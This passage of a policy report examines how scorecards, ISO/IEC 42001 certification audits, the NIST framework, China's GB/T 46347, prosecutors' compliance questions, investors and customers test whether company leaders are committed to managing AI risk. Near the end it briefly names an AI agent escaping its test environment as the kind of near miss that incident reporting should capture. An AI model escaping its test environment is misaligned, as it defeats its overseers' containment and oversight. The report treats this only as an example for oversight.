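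Its president, Max Tegmark, also uses the results to criticise the industry. When the previous edition appeared, he told Fortune (2025) that companies pursuing superintelligence had no plan for managing it safely, and that reviewers had found this "kind of jarring". The panel includes the head of Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation.

Reviewers, rather than the institute, assign the domain grades, and the institute publishes the evidence it gives them, so a sceptic can repeat the grading. But the institute chooses the indicators, compiles the evidence and scores the whistleblowing policies itself. Its outlook probably affects the harshness of the grades more than the ranking of the companies. The White House study used a different rubric and different graders, and it also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in its top three. That slightly eases the concern about bias, but both scorecards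 reward disclosure and would tend to favour the same well-documented companies.

### Which questions about leaders a scorecard can answer

The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also says its focus on documented practices may lead it to undervalue safety culture. Scorecards are therefore strongest on questions that can be answered from public documents.

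| Question about senior leaders | What a scorecard can establish | What needs inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Who may approve or stop a release? | Whether the framework names a person or body | Who decided in practice |
| Have leaders weakened a promise? | The change in wording and its date | Who asked for the change, and why |
| Do leaders support binding rules? | Public positions, testimony and disclosed donations | Amendments that lobbyists sought in private |
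| Do safety teams have enough resources? | What the company chooses to disclose | Payroll, computing logs and refused requests |
| Did leaders wait for safety advice? | Very little | Dated recommendations and approvals |
| Do staff believe that leaders would delay a launch? | Leaks, resignations and court cases | A confidential survey of all staff |

Scorecards can still help a reviewer who later gains access. The institute publishes the companies' survey answers in full, and some are specific enough to test, such as how long an outside evaluator had a model before release. An auditor could compare those answers with the access logs and find out who approved any that were wrong.

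## How other firms' leadership commitment is checked

Public scorecards cover only a few AI developers. Thousands of other companies build AI into their products or use it to decide whom to hire, insure or lend to. To judge whether these companies' senior leaders take the risks seriously, customers, investors and regulators rely mainly on methods from older industries, such as certification audits, prosecutors' questions, shareholder disclosures and supplier questionnaires.

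### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires of top management

A management-system certificate is an accredited body's finding that a company's processes meet a published standard. The main standard for AI is the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. India's edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), has the same text. China's version is the Standardization Administration of China's *Artificial Intelligence Management System* (2024), and the catalogue entry for SIST's *Information technology* (2026) lists a European edition.

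Clause 5, on leadership, requires top managers to set an AI policy and objectives that fit the company's strategy, build the standard's requirements into ordinary business processes, and make someone responsible for reporting to them on how well the system works. They must also provide the necessary resources. Clause 7.1 repeats this last duty in a single sentence but gives no amounts, so it is about as vague as the Seoul commitments.

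Clause 9.3 is easier to check. It requires top managers to review the whole system at planned intervals, using audit results, trends in failures and the status of actions from earlier reviews. The review must produce decisions about improvements and any changes the system needs, and the company must keep a record of them. IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* explains that any organisation that wants a certificate must meet the standard's clauses. A company can, however, leave out controls listed in the standard's annex if it justifies doing so.

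A company can meet all these requirements with little involvement from its chief executive. The company chooses which part of the business the system covers, and "top management" then means the people who run that part. If a bank certified only its chatbot division, the auditor would interview the division's head instead of the bank's chief executive. Internal audit results must reach "relevant managers", but not necessarily the board.

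The company also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and chooses the "designated management" who must approve any risks that remain after safeguards. This approval requirement is the closest the standard comes to assigning decision rights over a release.

### A certification audit, step by step

A company with 600 employees that sells software for ranking job applicants might hire an accredited certification body. The certification body audits in two stages, following separate international rules.

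In stage 1, the auditor reads the company's documents to decide whether it is ready for stage 2. These documents include the AI policy, the risk assessments, the list of controls the company uses or excludes, and records of its internal audits and management reviews. If top managers have not yet held a review, the auditor will normally postpone stage 2.

Stage 2 usually follows some weeks later. The auditor interviews top managers and staff and examines a sample of records to test whether the company does what its documents describe. According to Hicomply (2025), which sells compliance software, auditors often look for meeting records, resource allocations and policy approvals as evidence that leaders are involved.

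These records are more useful when the auditor compares them. Suppose the minutes of a March review show that bias tests were finishing late and that the chief executive agreed to hire two more testers. The auditor can ask the chief executive what she decided, ask the personnel department when it advertised the jobs, and ask the existing testers whether anyone joined.

If the company never tried to fill the jobs, the auditor can record a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement. The company then has to correct the problem, look for its cause, check for similar failures elsewhere and review whether the remedy worked. The company can still be certified with a minor nonconformity if the auditor accepts its plan to fix the problem, but a major one, such as having no management review at all, blocks certification until the auditor has verified the fix.

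A certificate normally lasts three years. The auditor returns for a shorter surveillance visit at least once a year and does a full audit before renewal. These visits are particularly useful for judging leaders, because an executive who prepared well for the first interview may struggle to explain a year later why the company still has not hired the testers. The certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the company does not fix serious problems.

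Outsiders learn little from this process. The certificate shows the company's name, the standard, the scope and the dates, but the audit report normally stays private. A company with six minor nonconformities about leadership gets the same certificate as a company with none.

### Do certificates change what companies do?

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to have measured its long-term effects, but researchers have studied older management standards for decades. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examined American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. These workplaces were already safer than comparable ones before certification, so the certificate helped to identify safer companies. Certification also reduced their injuries and illnesses by about a fifth.

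*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) had less encouraging results for worker safety. It compared Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001, a standard for product and service quality, with similar companies that did not. The adopters' sales grew faster and their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not fall. This is unsurprising because ISO 9001 is not mainly about worker safety, but it is a warning against treating a certificate as evidence about a risk that the audit barely covered.

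Studies of ISO 14001, the environmental standard, suggest that a company's effort matters as much as its certificate. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that certified American facilities complied better with air pollution law. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that facilities that implemented the standard thoroughly performed better than those that did so superficially, although both held the same certificate. *ISO Certificates as Organizational Degrees?* (Boiral, 2012) compared certification to a student's exams, with companies cramming shortly before the audit.

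Certification bodies also have a conflict of interest, because the companies they audit choose and pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested how much this matters at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported that emissions were just below the legal limit when they were above it. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

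Auditors may be more tempted to be lenient when judging leadership than they were when measuring pollution in Gujarat, because an opinion that leaders are "committed" can't be checked with a second instrument, as a pollution reading can. Accreditation bodies supervise AI certifiers and sometimes watch them work, but this is a weaker safeguard than having someone other than the company choose the auditor.

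### The NIST framework

Some companies follow a risk framework without seeking a certificate. The best-known American one is the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage.

Most of the leadership provisions are under "govern". Provision 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. Others call for clear, documented roles and for a culture of critical thinking that puts safety first. Under "manage", the company has to decide whether development or deployment should proceed. Together these provisions make executives responsible for releases more directly than clause 5 of ISO/IEC 42001 does.

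NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify the companies that use it. A company can therefore truthfully say that it uses the framework after adopting only the parts it likes. The framework's Govern 2.3 provision makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk. Outsiders should ask for the company's record of how it applied that provision to a particular product, including the name of the executive who accepted the risk.

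### China's graded assessment

The Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 46347-2025* (2025), which took effect on 5 October 2025, is a standard for grading how well companies manage AI risk. It covers planning, communication, assessment, treatment, monitoring and review. Companies receive a score that places them on a scale from "initial" to "optimisation", according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026), a briefing for European standards bodies.

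Leadership comes first in the standard's planning section. The Future of Life Institute describes what appears to be the same standard, and says article 5.1.1 assesses whether senior leaders set clear policies and objectives for AI risk, provide sufficient resources and assign defined responsibilities. Customers could learn more from a grade than from a pass, especially if companies published their results for this article separately. However, the assessment mainly rewards companies for having policies, budgets and roles, which they can have even if their leaders routinely overrule risk managers.

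The standard is voluntary, but SESEC thinks it could become a practical condition for doing business in China, as other voluntary standards there have. The China Electronics Standardization Institute has announced pilot assessments in the software, internet, finance and defence industries. The institute also helped draft the standard, so it has an interest in the pilots appearing successful. Companies that helped draft it, including SenseTime and iFlytek, may have similar interests.

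The Chinese frontier developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have not published safety frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute reports that they signed industry commitments that call for each company to designate a leader responsible for AI safety and security. This is easy to check by asking each company for the person's name, position and date of appointment.

### Prosecutors' questions about senior commitment

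When American prosecutors investigate a company for a crime, they have to judge its leaders' sincerity. A company with a serious compliance programme may avoid charges, pay a smaller fine or escape an outside monitor, so every company under investigation has a reason to claim to have one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Redline Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs March 2023 v. Sept. 2024* (2024) lists questions that help prosecutors tell a real programme from what it calls a "paper program".

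To assess senior leaders' commitment, prosecutors ask what concrete actions leaders have taken and whether managers tolerated greater risks to win new business. They also ask whether leaders "persisted in that commitment in the face of competing interests or business objectives". Outsiders would like to apply a very similar test of conduct under pressure to AI developers.

Prosecutors assess the autonomy of the compliance staff who run the programme by asking whether those staff report directly to anyone on the board, how often they meet directors, and whether senior managers are present at those meetings. They compare the compliance function's pay, rank and access to decision-makers with those of other important departments. They also ask whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because compliance staff raised concerns.

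Prosecutors ask when a company has refused its compliance staff's requests for resources, and on what grounds. They also compare the technology the company uses to find business opportunities with the technology it uses to detect risks. This comparison would work well for AI developers. If a developer gives its sales team excellent customer data but leaves safety staff to search incident logs by hand, its leaders probably give sales a higher priority than safety, even if the safety budget is large.

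These questions are better than clause 5 for judging leaders because most of them are about events, and prosecutors can use subpoenas to check the answers. But prosecutors normally begin this process only after they suspect a crime, and a company's failure to follow its own safety framework is not in itself a federal crime. Prosecutors consider the programme both at the time of the offence and when they decide whether to bring charges, so leaders can also earn credit for improvements they made after getting caught. An outsider using the same questions should keep the two periods separate.

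### What investors can see

Investors in listed companies mostly rely on what the companies disclose about their boards. The number of S&P 500 companies with a committee responsible for AI oversight more than tripled in 2025, according to an Ernst & Young analysis cited in TechTarget's *Does your organization need an AI ethics committee?*. In an October review of Fortune 100 filings that year, Ernst & Young found that 40 percent of the companies had assigned AI oversight to a board committee, up from 11 percent a year earlier.

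Such a rapid increase is weak evidence that leaders' attitudes have changed. A company can join the 40 percent by adding a sentence about AI to its audit committee's charter, without scheduling any more time to discuss it. Like the later adopters of executive pay plans in Westphal and Zajac's research, some of these companies may be doing what investors have come to expect. An investor would learn more by asking how often the committee discussed AI that year and whether it changed any management decisions.

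Companies also set up committees of managers, whose powers vary widely. TechTarget reports that the AI governance committee at BlackLine, an accounting software company, has the final say on ethical and risk issues and can delay or halt a deployment. Other committees only give advice. Zahra Timsah, who runs I-Gentic AI, calls a committee that cannot influence or stop deployment "ethics theater". Her company sells AI governance software, but whether a committee has that power is still a good test.

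A company may have sensible reasons not to create a committee. Zapier, which makes software for automating office work, gave a committee's work to its existing leadership, legal and technology teams. Investors who only check for a committee would mark Zapier down even if its executives follow the risks more closely than executives at companies that have one.

Shareholders can vote against directors they distrust. Since 2025, Glass Lewis, which advises large investors on how to vote, has said it may recommend opposing directors if poor oversight of AI materially harms shareholders. This gives directors an incentive to oversee AI carefully, but investors act after the damage and mainly care about their own losses. Harm that falls entirely on other people might not affect the share price.

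### What customers ask before they buy

Business customers usually check a supplier with a procurement questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published a standard one for AI in 2025, and many large buyers write their own. Its questions may cover who is accountable for AI risk, whether the board reviews it, how the supplier tests its systems and which certificates it holds. The customer's security or purchasing staff then ask about any worrying answers, and some answers may become binding promises in the contract.

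A supplier's sales or security staff normally fill in the questionnaire, often by copying answers from earlier ones, and may never have met the executive they name. A buyer can test the answer by requesting a half-hour call with that executive and asking about the last product the company delayed. For a large contract, the buyer can also demand the right to inspect records and to cancel without penalty if the answers prove false.

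Customers have more power than investors to insist on details before anything goes wrong, but only if the supplier needs their business. A small software company may change its procedures to win one hospital's contract. A frontier lab with millions of customers is more likely to send the hospital a link to its standard documents. Customers also ask mainly about harms to themselves, such as leaked data or wrong answers. A hospital has little reason to press the lab on whether its next model could help somebody build a biological weapon.

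### Certificates at the frontier labs

Some frontier developers hold the same certificates as ordinary software companies. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certification for its AI management system. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have certificates that cover named products or cloud services, such as Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

The scope matters especially for the last three. An audit of Google's cloud services may examine how the company manages risks to cloud customers but not how Google DeepMind decides to train or release a frontier model. The top managers the auditor interviews may also not be the people who make those decisions. Before relying on a certificate, a reader should check whether its scope includes model development and ask the company which executives counted as top management.

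OpenAI wrote in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework informed its approach, a claim that no auditor can test. The only ISO certification it named was for ISO 27001, an information security standard. OpenAI also promised to assess its own framework at least once every 12 months, but it did not specify who must take part, and it left its legal department to consider when further assessments are needed. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check that top managers took part in such a review.

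### How the checks compare

| Company | Standard | Who checks | What the public sees | Possible sanction | Main harm at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An international standard, with the company's own risk criteria | An accredited body that the company pays | The certificate and its scope | Loss of the certificate | Faulty, unfair or insecure AI products |
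| Chinese company in a pilot assessment | GB/T 46347-2025 | Assessors using a national scoring method | Depends on the company | Possibly lost business | Bias, privacy breaches and misuse |
| Company under US criminal investigation | Criminal law and the prosecutors' questions | The Justice Department | Usually only charges or a settlement | Prosecution, a fine or a monitor | Crimes such as bribery and fraud |
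| Large listed company | Disclosure rules and investors' expectations | Shareholders and their advisers | Annual filings | Votes against directors, or lawsuits | Financial losses |
| AI supplier | The customer's questionnaire | The customer's staff | Nothing | A lost contract | Harm to the customer |
| Frontier lab | Mainly its own safety framework | Evaluators it has agreed to admit, and some regulators | The framework, model reports and some assessments | Fines, and damage to its reputation | Mass casualties or loss of control |

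An outsider can read who approves a release at OpenAI or Anthropic, but could rarely find this out about a certified maker of recruitment software. Frontier labs' own rules can also be more specific than a general standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which does not single out the argument that competitors already pose a similar risk. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if a decision to proceed depends heavily on that argument.

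The labs do worse on routine auditing. Even a 50-person company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has to run internal audits at planned intervals or risk losing the certificate. Anthropic has promised compliance reviews and OpenAI has promised outside audits of its security controls, but in the same comparison the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI described no audit function, internal or external.

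### Why frontier labs are harder to check

This is partly because labs write their own thresholds. Companies also set their own risk criteria under ISO/IEC 42001, but the recruitment software company has to obey discrimination law as well, which gives its auditor an outside standard to check against. Hardly any such standard exists for catastrophic AI risk.

Also, few auditors could judge whether a lab's thresholds are reasonable. ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard, sets competence requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems. These requirements may produce auditors who understand ordinary AI products, but judging whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with a pathogen takes specialist biologists and secret or expensive tests. The labs employ many of the people who can do this work.

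The third cause is that catastrophic harms are too rare to leave a loss record. Factories have enough accidents for researchers to measure whether a certificate works, and for insurers to charge careless owners more. Suppose one AI developer has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with each release, and a more careless one has a 1 percent chance. After 50 releases each, the first would have a 95 percent chance of a clean record (0.999⁵⁰), and the second a 61 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰). Most likely, neither would have had a catastrophe, and their records would look identical despite a tenfold difference in risk.

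Aviation has a similar difficulty because crashes are rare, and it deals with this partly by collecting reports of near misses. AI developers could do the same with incidents such as an agent escaping its test environment or a safeguard failing without serious harm. The reports would help in judging leaders if they recorded when executives learned of each incident and what they did next. But a company that looks harder will find more incidents, so regulators should not treat a high count as proof of careless leadership.
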